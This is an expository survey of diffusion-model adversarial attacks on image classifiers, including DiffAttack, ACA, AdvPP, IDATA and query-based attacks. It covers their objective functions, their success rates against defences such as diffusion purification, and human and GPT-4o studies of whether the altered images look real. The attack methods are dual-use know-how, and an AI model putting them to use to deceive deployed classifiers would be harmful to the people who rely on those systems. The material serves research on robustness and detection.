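In 2023 attackers began to use diffusion models, which can generate convincing photographs from random noise. These attacks redraw parts of a picture, so they can change its texture and content as well as its colours. Defenders use the same models to clean pictures before classifying them.

### How a diffusion model encodes and regenerates an image

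Many of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the latent has 28 by 28 positions with four numbers each, or 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. The model regenerates a picture as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a latent, z₀.
2. The model mixes the latent with random noise ε, giving $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
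3. A neural network estimates the noise in z_t, with a caption as a guide.
4. The model removes the estimated noise, adds back slightly less, and repeats step 3 until none is left.
5. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Adding a lot of random noise in step 2 would produce a different picture, so attackers use DDIM inversion. It runs a deterministic version of the denoising backwards to find a noisy latent that leads back to almost the same photograph. They then alter this latent and denoise it.

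If ᾱ_t is 0.64, the clean latent has a weight of 0.8 and the noise has a weight of 0.6. When an entry of the noisy latent is 0.5 and the network estimates its noise as −0.5, the clean value is (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1. An attacker then raises the entry to 0.6. If the noise estimate stays the same, the clean value rises to 1.125 and the change remains. If the estimate rises to about −0.33, the clean value is still 1 and the change is removed. Because the network was trained on photographs, it tends to remove isolated irregularities and keep changes that could belong to a picture, such as a different weave in a cloth.

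Changing one latent position affects a block of at least 8 by 8 pixels after decoding, so an attack on the latent can hardly produce an isolated white pixel. How much of the scene changes depends on the latent's noise level, because early denoising steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail. An attacker who alters only a lightly noised latent therefore mostly changes texture.

### DiffAttack

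Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack. It inverts a photograph part of the way and then adjusts the noisy latent z_t with gradients to minimise

$$-\alpha\,J(x',y)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)+\gamma\,\|S-S_{\text{fix}}\|_2^2,$$

where x′ is the decoded picture and y its correct label. The term J is the error of a substitute classifier.

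The other two terms use attention maps, the tables of weights that the diffusion model computes while denoising. The cross-attention map Ā records how strongly the model connects each part of the picture with the caption, which is the object's name. If four parts have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance of the weights is about 0.07, and if all four have 0.25, it is zero. Lowering the variance breaks the link between the word and the object. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a change that confuses the diffusion model in this way should also confuse classifiers the attacker cannot examine.

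The self-attention map S records which parts of the picture resemble each other, and so captures its layout. The last term keeps this map close to S_fix, the map from an unaltered copy of the latent. Chen and colleagues tried altering the encoded caption instead of the latent, but the resulting images transferred poorly to other models.

Fazlija and colleagues found that DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background. It often made textures unrealistically smooth or damaged written text. Lettering is probably vulnerable because each latent position represents 64 pixels with only four numbers, and because people notice a misshapen letter more readily than a misshapen leaf. The excessive sharpness that Pan and colleagues criticise can occur in the same image if the model removes faint texture and sharpens the remaining outlines.

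### Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack

Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA) also dates from 2023. It maps the photograph into a diffusion model's latent space and searches there for a nearby latent that fools the classifier. In theory, realistic pictures occupy a small region of the space of all possible pixel grids, so a search confined to that region should produce only realistic ones. Calculating gradients through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so ACA uses an approximation that skips the intermediate steps.

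ACA's most common fault is that it redraws the scene. According to Fazlija and colleagues, its results are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with an abstract main object and a much simpler background. In tests by Pan and colleagues, ACA's images were also further from the originals than DiffAttack's, with LPIPS distances of 0.38 to 0.39 compared with 0.13 to 0.14. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) measured similarity using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, with higher scores for images that are more alike. ACA scored 0.51 to 0.53, DiffAttack 0.63 to 0.76, and the recolouring attacks ColorFool and Natural Color Fool 0.95 to 0.96.

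Scores computed without the original image do not reflect any of this. ACA had the highest NIMA score of the nine attacks that Song and colleagues compared, at 5.38, against 5.26 for ColorFool and 4.90 for Natural Color Fool. *SCA* (2024), which presents a related attack, attributes the natural look and aesthetic quality of such pictures to Stable Diffusion.

The redrawing also makes ACA's success rates harder to interpret. If an abstract lizard no longer looks like a lizard to people, a classifier that doesn't label it a lizard hasn't made a mistake. Fazlija and colleagues asked participants whether pictures looked modified, and the answers don't show what people would call the object.

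### AdvPP

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as drawing a picture at random from a suitable distribution. Their method, AdvPP, multiplies two densities:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_{\text{tar}})\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}}),\qquad p_{\text{vic}}\propto e^{-c\,\mathcal L(x,\,y_{\text{tar}})}.$$

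The density p_vic is high for pictures that the classifier gives the wrong label y_tar, because the classifier's loss ℒ is low for those pictures. The density p_dis is high for pictures that resemble the original, x_ori. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the classifier.

For example, on some common scale, an untouched photograph might have a p_vic of 0.01 and a p_dis of 0.9, a slightly redrawn one 0.6 and 0.5, and a picture of something else 0.9 and 0.001. The products are 0.009, 0.3 and 0.0009, so a random draw weighted by these products would pick the slightly redrawn photograph about 97% of the time.

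AdvPP uses a generative model for p_dis. The attacker either trains this model on altered versions of the original that keep its meaning, or adapts an existing diffusion model to the original. At each denoising step, the attack shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers ℒ, while the diffusion model keeps it close to the original.

Fazlija and colleagues observed that AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and warps things in the background. If the attacker counts small distortions as changes that preserve meaning, p_dis will allow some warping, which may explain this fault.

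Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPP gets past defences more often than earlier attacks and that people have difficulty detecting its changes. Fazlija and colleagues ran six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs against a ResNet-50 with adversarial training for L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Their results support the claim about human detection better than the claim about defences, although even AdvPP's pictures looked less real to people than ordinary photographs.

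| Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 |
| ACA | 42.8 |
| cAdv | 30.8 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 |

A larger c would probably raise AdvPP's success rate and make its changes more visible. The table compares the attacks at one setting each, so an attack that degrades the image more has an advantage.

### Natural Color Fool against filters and learned denoising

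*Natural Color Fool* tests six recolouring attacks against several defences. The attacks altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool Inception-v3, and VGG-19 then classified the altered images, either directly or after one of four treatments. ComDefend is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs a picture, and NRP is one trained to remove adversarial changes. The table shows the percentage of images that VGG-19 misclassified.

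| Images | No defence | JPEG | ComDefend | NRP | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| SemanticAdv | 45.8 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 33.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 34.4 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 27.8 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 31.1 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 31.2 | 47.4 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 37.9 |

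JPEG compression, ComDefend and NRP all raised Natural Color Fool's success rate. The paper explains that these defences leave the new colours in place and damage features the classifier needs, such as an egret's feathers. But they also cause errors on unaltered photographs, which account for most of the apparent increase. Subtracting the error rate on unaltered photographs from the success rate leaves 46 percentage points for Natural Color Fool without a defence, 45 with JPEG or ComDefend, and 49 with NRP. ColorFool under ComDefend is an exception, with the difference growing from 20 points to 38.

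The earlier finding that filters remove fine noise but leave broad changes holds for these three treatments and for denoising inside the classifier. An adversarially trained ResNeXt network that smooths its own internal features misclassified 60.1% of Natural Color Fool's images and 19.8% of unaltered ones. A system that resizes and pads the picture at random misclassified 26.0% of the attack's images, and one that uses a denoiser trained to protect the classifier's high-level features misclassified 23.5%. These rates are lower, but the two systems misclassified only 2.4% and 2.0% of unaltered images, so the attack still raised their error rates more than tenfold.

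Greyscale conversion works differently because it removes the colour. Natural Color Fool's margin over unaltered photographs shrinks from 46 points to 11, SemanticAdv's from 34 to 7, and cAdv's from 12 to 1. ReColorAdv keeps 8 of its 9 points, presumably because it also changes lightness.

This defence raises the error rate on ordinary photographs from 11.4% to 26.7%. Training the classifier on grey pictures from the start should make that increase smaller, but an attacker can then change lightness instead, as Laidlaw and Feizi's test of a greyscale network showed.

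### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds noise to an incoming picture and has a diffusion model regenerate it before classification. The noise should hide fine adversarial patterns. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 40 on the 0 to 255 scale hides a change of 4 to a single pixel. But if an attacker raises a whole patch of 1,000 pixels by 4, the noise in the patch's average is only about 40/√1,000 = 1.3, so the change is still detectable. A diffusion model might keep the brighter patch, because photographs contain such patches, but it is unlikely to restore a fine pattern that photographs never contain.

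By this argument, recolourings should survive purification much better than noise does. Pan and colleagues provide a test. They made images to fool Mixer-B, a classifier built from simple fully connected layers, and measured how far each attack's success rate fell when the images were purified first. The table gives the success rates left after subtracting the reported falls. DiffPure is the standard form of diffusion purification, and the guided version steers the regenerated image towards its input.

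| Attack | No defence | NRP | DiffPure | Guided purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM (noise) | 100 | 60.0 | 47.6 | 40.5 |
| PI-FGSM (noise) | 100 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| ReColorAdv | 97.8 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| cAdv | 100 | 76.7 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| DiffAttack | 83.1 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 56.6 |
| ACA | 92.5 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| IDATA | 96.4 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 88.4 |

The recolourings held up better than noise against NRP, but hardly better against DiffPure. Under DiffPure, ReColorAdv lost 48 percentage points, about as much as the two noise attacks, and cAdv lost 39. The distinction between fine and broad changes therefore predicts the result for a learned denoiser but is a poor predictor for diffusion purification.

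How well an attack transfers to other classifiers is a better guide to how well it survives purification. The images made for Mixer-B by the two noise attacks and the two recolourings fooled ten other classifiers 25% to 31% of the time on average, and purification reduced these attacks' success the most. The images from DiffAttack, ACA and IDATA fooled the other classifiers 53% to 57% of the time, and purification reduced their success far less. ReColorAdv and cAdv adjust colours using the target's own gradients, so their success may depend on an exact balance of tints that affects only that classifier. Regenerating the picture could upset this balance while leaving the colours looking much the same. The diffusion model may instead shift odd colours towards common ones. Comparing colours before and after purification would show which happens, but Pan and colleagues report only success rates.

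Natural Color Fool was not among the attacks tested. It might survive purification better than the other two recolourings, since it transfers well and uses colours from real scenes.

DiffAttack's resistance fits a prediction by Chen and colleagues. Its altered latent passes through a diffusion model's denoising before it becomes a picture, so the parts of the change that denoising easily removes are already gone. But none of these attacks took the purifier into account, and an attacker who calculates gradients through it could do better.

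The success rates after purification also include mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. Mixer-B misclassified 17.5% of unaltered photographs even without purification, and regenerating a photograph is likely to add more errors. The 47.6% for DI-FGSM therefore overstates how much of that attack survives, but Pan and colleagues give no error rate for purified, unaltered photographs that would show by how much.

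### IDATA

IDATA, Pan and colleagues' own 2026 attack, was the least affected by every purifier. Unlike DiffAttack, it processes two linked copies of the latent with exactly reversible steps, so it can recompute earlier steps instead of storing them. This cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and lets the attack work through more denoising steps.

IDATA also changes only the low frequencies of the latent. A Haar wavelet transform replaces each block of 2 by 2 latent values with a scaled average and three differences. The attack adds δ to the scaled average, which raises all four values by δ/2. After decoding, each change affects an area of at least 16 by 16 pixels.

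In Pan and colleagues' own test, adding the restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, which contradicts their claim that it makes images transfer better. It also lowered LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, meaning the images were more faithful to the originals.

IDATA was compared with eight other attacks on images made with each of four classifiers in turn. Its average success rate on the other classifiers was between 43.0% and 65.0%, only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than ACA's. It had a much larger advantage in fidelity, with ACA's LPIPS distance almost three times as great. Against four adversarially trained classifiers, the success rates of images made with Mixer-B were 62.8% for IDATA, 61.0% for ACA, 47.5% for DiffAttack, 31.7% for cAdv and 26.3% for ReColorAdv.

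### Attacks that query the target

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, replaced the substitute classifier with queries to the real one. After each of the last five of 20 denoising steps, their attack tries small random changes to the latent, decodes the results and records the target's probabilities. It then updates the latent, giving more weight to directions that raised the probability of a wrong label and changing no entry by more than 0.1 per update. The attack uses up to 720 queries per picture.

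They compared six versions of it with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones, so a lower number means a stronger attack. APA-GC is a version of the attack in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which handles visual consistency and attack strength in separate stages.

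| Images | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, adversarially trained (%) | FID, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4 | 83.2 | 57.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 58.4 | – | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4 | 43.9 | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6 | 35.4 | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | 17.7 | 16.5 | 72.0 |
| Score-based attack, 720 queries | 12.1 | 9.6 | 59.6 |

The score-based attack has an advantage because it uses the target classifier's output to adapt each picture, while the other attacks never see that output. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much several hundred queries help than of which way of altering a picture works best. Adversarial training does not alter the input picture, so these results do not show whether the images would still fool the classifier after JPEG compression or purification.

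An optional step steers the denoising towards the caption for the label that the target model ranks second. This lowered the average accuracy of ordinary classifiers to 6.1% but raised FID to 67.4, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that features of the wrong object can appear in the image. Searching instead for a slightly altered encoding of the original caption raised FID by at most 0.7.

Both this paper and Pan and colleagues' report an FID of 57.8 for unaltered photographs, which suggests that they used the same photographs and reference. Yet ACA scores 64.8 in this paper and between 76.6 and 85.3 in Pan and colleagues' tests. That gap is larger than most of the differences between attacks in either paper, so a lead of a few points over a competitor's attack may only reflect how that attack was run.

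The defence tests for Natural Color Fool and IDATA did not include reducing the number of colour levels, but a result from Chen, Cheng and colleagues hints at how this might affect diffusion-made images. They adapted an older attack that uses only the target model's predicted label and moves the altered picture as close to the original as it can while keeping the wrong label. Many of these pictures returned to the right label when saved with the usual 256 levels per channel. ResNet-50 classified 37.9% of the saved pictures correctly when the attack used 360 queries and 45.2% when it used 7,200, because the longer search ended closer to the decision boundary. Coarser rounding would presumably return more of them to the right label. The result agrees with those for feature squeezing, where an attack's margin past the boundary often mattered as much as the kind of change.

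### Edits by text prompt

Song and colleagues' Adversarial Scenario Attack uses a language model and an image editor instead of altering a latent directly. The language model, Gemma 4, can read images and proposes edits to the background, the weather, or an object's material and colour. The editor, FLUX.2, makes these edits, and the attack keeps and combines the ones that most lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. With at most 100 queries per picture, it fooled eight classifiers, including two with adversarial training, 78% to 98% of the time.

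Song and colleagues compared the new attack's images with those of older attacks, making the images against each of three classifiers in turn. The new attack had an FID of 60 to 62 (lower is better), against 65 to 67 for ACA and 52 to 72 for DiffAttack. The recolouring attacks did better, with 41 to 47 for Natural Color Fool and 43 to 49 for ColorFool. On NIMA, which rates image quality, the new attack scored 5.30, second to ACA.

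Some edits mislead classifiers on photographs other than the ones they were found for. When Song and colleagues applied the successful prompts unchanged to other photographs of the same kinds of object, classifiers misclassified 42% to 44% on average. With prompts from a version without the guided search, they misclassified 27% to 31%. Both ranges include photographs that the classifiers would have misclassified without the edits. Gemma 4 both proposes the edits and checks whether the edited pictures look natural.

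### Detection by a vision-language model

The defence tests in these papers measure whether a classifier still makes mistakes, so they don't provide a detection rate. Fazlija and colleagues measured detection with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. They gave it one picture at a time, with instructions based on those for their human participants, and asked for a rating on the same scale from −2 to +2. The table counts a negative rating, which means the picture looks modified, as a detection.

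| Images | Detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7 |
| cAdv | 90.2 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7 |
| ACA | 61.4 |
| AdvPP | 29.5 |

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the unaltered photographs positively, so its false-alarm rate was at most 4.2%. Feature squeezing with a 2×2 median filter had caught only 14% of SemanticAdv's images made for an ordinary ResNet-50, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. GPT-4o's rating depends on the picture's appearance, and a red lizard looks wrong even when filtering the image doesn't change the classifier's answer.

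Both rates probably overstate how well GPT-4o would perform in practice. Fazlija and colleagues removed photographs with obvious edits from their collection by hand, whereas a website's users would upload many filtered and retouched pictures that GPT-4o might flag. The adversarial images had to fool an adversarially trained classifier, so the recolouring attacks may have used more garish colours than they need against an ordinary network. Mild recolourings would be harder for this kind of detector to catch, as would AdvPP's images, of which GPT-4o missed about 70%.

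## What people notice: human tests, 2018–2026

Hosseini and Poovendran did not test SemanticAdv's images on viewers. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers on ColorFool, DiffAttack and ACA used only automated scores. Among researchers who did test viewers, some asked which of two pictures was real, others which of two altered pictures was better to share, and others whether a single picture looked modified. An attack can do well on one question and badly on another.

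### Picking the real picture

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In each trial, a worker saw an altered and an unaltered picture for three seconds, then chose the realistic one. For each attack, the researchers made 600 pairs from 200 altered pictures. At least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 people took part in all. Because each altered picture appeared in three pairs on average, many pairs probably showed two different photographs, in which case workers could not find the alteration by comparing them.

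The score is the share of trials in which workers took the altered picture for the real one, and guessing would give 50%. The table also gives the share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression at quality 75 or a 3×3 median filter. The texture attack, from the same paper, adds some of another photograph's texture to a picture. Its results are a range because Bhattad and colleagues tested four versions.

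| Attack | Chosen as real (%) | Still fools after JPEG (%) | Still fools after median filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 50.6 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 49.7 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| cAdv, hints from 8 clusters | 47.6 | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| cAdv, 4 clusters | 47.3 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| cAdv, 2 clusters | 43.7 | 46.6 | 46.5 |
| cAdv, 1 cluster | 42.7 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Texture attack | 40.6–43.3 | 31.5–36.3 | 34.9–42.8 |

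Images from the two restricted attacks were the hardest for people to spot but the least resistant to filtering. Within cAdv, each increase in colour freedom made the images more resistant to both filters and easier for people to spot.

Bhattad and colleagues concluded that workers struggled to tell cAdv's images from real ones. Suppose workers always recognised a share p of the altered pictures and guessed on the rest. They would then choose the altered picture as the real one (1 − p)/2 of the time, so scores of 47.3% and 42.7% would mean they recognised about 5% and 15% of the altered pictures. Those figures are low, but workers had only three seconds to study two pictures. Careless answers would also pull the score towards 50%, and the researchers discarded only workers who finished in under 30 seconds. The set-up also affects the result. In *SemanticAdv* (2019), on the later face-editing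 attack of that name, viewers had two seconds per pair and chose Carlini and Wagner's images over the originals in only 30% of trials.

### Picking the picture to share

Zhao and colleagues showed workers an original image with two altered versions below it and asked which version they would find more acceptable to share on a site such as Facebook. They thought it unrealistic to ask whether people can tell an altered image from its original, since people who come across such images rarely have the original.

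The researchers first tuned ColorFool, cAdv, ReColorAdv and AdvCF to fool unfamiliar classifiers about equally often, so that no attack could look better by being weaker. They used the 222 of 1,000 photographs on which all four attacks succeeded. They mixed in trials with two identical versions to find careless workers, and kept the ten most reliable judgements of each comparison. About three quarters of the workers, 262 people, contributed to the final results. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured the attack in the row over the one in the column.

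| | ReColorAdv | cAdv | ColorFool | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7 | – | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| AdvCF | 32.9 | 32.0 | 60.1 | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3 | 26.0 | – | 39.9 |

cAdv consistently ranks first and ColorFool last. *Natural Color Fool*, however, reported higher NIMA scores for ColorFool than for cAdv or ReColorAdv. The two papers used different settings, but a 74% preference for cAdv is hard to reconcile with a higher NIMA score for ColorFool.

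Zhao and colleagues asked workers which of two pictures was more acceptable, but not whether either one looked altered. The more acceptable picture may still look wrong. Because workers could see the original, some may have picked the version closer to it, which would favour ReColorAdv because it caps how far each colour can move.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with about a hundred teams. The organisers ranked entries in the first two stages by an automated score that multiplied the success rate by measures based on FID and LPIPS. In the final, they ran each finalist's method on 5,000 new photographs and had people judge the images that fooled the classifiers.

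Five annotators saw each altered picture beside its original. They voted on whether its meaning had changed, and each gave it one of five quality grades. An entry's total was

$$S=\sum_{\text{successful images}} S_s\times\frac{S_q}{5},$$

where S_s is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was the same and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average grade. The paper lists the best grade as 1 and the worst as 5, although the formula rewards high numbers, so the annotators or the organisers must have used the reverse order. A perfect entry would have scored 5,000.

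The winning team scored 2,210 and the runner-up 2,114. The winners reported average quality grades of 2.85 for their own images and 2.3 for the runner-up's, counting images with a changed meaning as zero. Dividing each score by 1,000 times the average grade gives success rates of about 78% for the winner and 92% for the runner-up. The winner therefore fooled the classifiers less often but came first because its images looked better.

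The winning method added noise under an L-infinity cap instead of changing colours. It tried caps from 4 to 64 levels and stopped at the smallest that misled a separate set of classifiers. A restricted attack therefore won a contest for unrestricted ones. The annotators' second-best grade required only good quality and a clearly identifiable object, so a picture with visible noise could still score well. The vote on meaning tested whether people would still give the picture its original label, which the Mechanical Turk studies did not test.

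The runner-up had the lowest automated score of the top five teams in the first stage, 42.4 against 71 to 88 for the others. The photographs and classifiers changed between stages, so human judgement is only one possible reason it rose to second place.

### How SCOOTER worked

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test whether people who see an altered picture on its own think it has been modified. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) originally planned to recruit 690 people for each of three attacks and have them rate pictures on a slider from −100 to +100. The finished study instead had 346 people, with 50 to 74 for each of six attacks, and used a five-point scale: definitely modified (−2), probably modified (−1), unsure (0), probably real (+1) and definitely real (+2).

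Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and went through these steps:

1. They took a colour-vision test with five images. One mistake ended the session, because someone who cannot see a colour change would make the attack look better than it is.
2. They read an explanation of common alterations, such as filters, noise, odd colours and sharpened edges, with examples.
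3. They looked at six pairs, each with one real and one edited picture, and had to pick out the edited one in at least five. The researchers had edited these by hand so as not to train people on any attack.
4. They rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack, in random order. They did not necessarily see both versions of any photograph.
5. Among these were six attention checks: three badly corrupted pictures and three with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two.

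Each attack had its own group of participants. A typical person took about 18 minutes and spent six or seven seconds on each picture. For four of the six attacks, the published numbers of people who finished, failed or dropped out add up to more than the number invited. This error makes the dropout rates uncertain but does not affect the ratings.

### Testing for equivalence

Most experiments test for a difference between two groups, which is statistically significant if it is too large to be a plausible accident. A small or noisy study often finds no significant difference even when the real difference is large, so such a result doesn't prove that people notice nothing unusual about an attacker's images. If it counted as proof, the easiest way for an attacker to pass would be to ask very few people.

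In an equivalence test, the attacker has to show that the difference is small. Fazlija and colleagues used the two one-sided tests procedure. Let d be the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones, and let the margin be 0.2. One test has to rule out that d is below −0.2, and the other that it is above 0.2. At the usual 5% level, an attack passes both if the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

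Three invented results show how this differs from the ordinary test:

| d | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.28 to 1.28 | No | −0.16 to 1.16 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.17 | No | −0.05 to 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Yes | 0.05 to 0.19 | Yes |

The first study found no significant difference, but altered pictures might still look more than a point less real. In the third study, people noticed a difference, but it was too small to matter by the chosen standard.

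Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on ratings of unaltered photographs. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The widest spread of group averages was 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92, so a margin of 0.2 covers the normal variation between groups. Nobody has shown that 0.2 is the smallest difference that would make a viewer suspicious, though the exact choice of margin turned out not to matter.

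### The ratings

None of the six attacks passed. The table orders them by the gap between the average ratings of real and altered pictures.

| Attack | Altered | Real | Gap | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31 |
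| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92 |

The size of the gaps shows that people see a difference. Failing an equivalence test does not prove this by itself, since a small study would fail too. But the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, and the p-value for the upper limit rounds to 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would have found very strong evidence that the gap exceeds 0.2.

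The unaltered photographs came from the same collection in all six experiments, but people found them less convincing when they were mixed with AdvPP's or ACA's images. People in those two experiments also took longer, at more than eight seconds per picture. Fazlija and colleagues think that subtler alterations made people doubt all the pictures. The gap between the ratings of unaltered and altered pictures is therefore a better measure than the rating of altered pictures alone, and by that measure ACA does slightly better than SemanticAdv despite a lower rating.

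Newer attacks did not always receive better ratings. SemanticAdv, the oldest and crudest of the six, did better than DiffAttack and far better than Natural Color Fool. The Natural Color Fool paper had argued that recolourings usually look more natural than texture changes because people are less likely to notice when groups of pixels change together. Bhattad and colleagues' scores for cAdv and the texture attack partly support this, but Natural Color Fool's own images received the lowest ratings in SCOOTER.

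### Fooling classifiers and fooling people

Fazlija and colleagues report no correlation between an attack's success rate and how well it escapes notice, but their averages suggest a trade-off. The two attacks that succeeded least often, AdvPP and SemanticAdv, made the most realistic images, and the attack that succeeded most often made the least realistic ones. The rank correlation between success rate and the average rating of altered images is −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. With only six attacks, a value that extreme could be due to chance.

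They added a seventh experiment with an attack from the team that won the 2021 competition. The winning entry was a restricted attack, so they used a related version without a pixel limit, which an attacker runs on a group of substitute classifiers. The results fit the trade-off. The altered images had an average rating of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and the gap of 1.01 was the smallest of all. But only 108 of 2,966 attempts (3.6%) fooled the target, and the attack failed the equivalence test as well.

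Within a single attack, the images that fooled more classifiers were not consistently easier to spot. Fazlija and colleagues ran each adversarial image through four ordinary classifiers and compared the number it fooled with its average human rating. The correlations ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv.

### Automated scores against human ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks on eight automated measures. They gave the best attack on each measure five points and the worst none, then added up the points. Natural Color Fool came first with 31, followed by SemanticAdv and DiffAttack with 21 each, cAdv with 19, AdvPP with 17 and ACA with 11. People had found Natural Color Fool's images the least real, and the attack whose images they found most real came fifth.

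Much of this comes from measures that compare whole sets of images using DINOv2 features. These features depend heavily on what a picture shows, and a photograph of a lizard still shows a lizard when it is tinted red. On the Fréchet distance, where lower is better, Natural Color Fool scored 147 and AdvPP scored 1,865.

Set size probably distorted that comparison and may explain part of the disagreement between the scores and the human ratings. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, because a few hundred images give a poor estimate of how hundreds of features vary together. Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images, while SemanticAdv had 420 and AdvPP had 241. SemanticAdv and AdvPP had the worst Fréchet distances. On the kernel distance, a related measure that usually depends much less on set size, they came first and second, in line with the human ratings of altered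 images.

TOPIQ, one of the eight, avoids this problem because it scores each altered picture against its own original. It is a neural network that uses what a picture shows to assess its distortions. Fazlija and colleagues found that its ranking of the attacks was the closest to the human ranking, though it gave AdvPP and Natural Color Fool almost the same average score, 0.36 and 0.35.

They then compared TOPIQ and 14 other full-reference scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings picture by picture. TOPIQ had the highest correlation with the ratings for four of the six attacks. The table also gives the average number of ratings per picture, calculated from the numbers of participants and rated pictures.

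| Attack | TOPIQ's correlation with people | Ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.46 | 8.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| ACA | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 3.4 |

Only one correlation exceeds 0.3. For four of the attacks, each picture's average rating came from only two or three people, so it partly reflects who happened to see the picture. That lowers the correlation with any score, however good. Natural Color Fool's ratings also had little room to vary, because most must have been close to −2. Neither explanation applies to AdvPP, whose pictures had ten ratings each and whose average was far from either end of the scale. TOPIQ's scores did not reflect what people noticed in those images, perhaps because slight warping in the background barely changes the comparison with the original.

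Participants never saw the original, so no-reference scores such as NIMA would have matched their task more closely, but neither comparison used such scores.

### GPT-4o as a substitute for viewers

GPT-4o, which had flagged nearly all of Natural Color Fool's images but fewer than a third of AdvPP's, judged each picture on its own. The table compares its average ratings with people's, and measures GPT-4o's gap from its average of 1.81 for unaltered photographs.

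| Attack | Altered, people | Altered, GPT-4o | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 2.39 | 3.32 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 2.59 | 3.22 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 2.72 | 3.31 |

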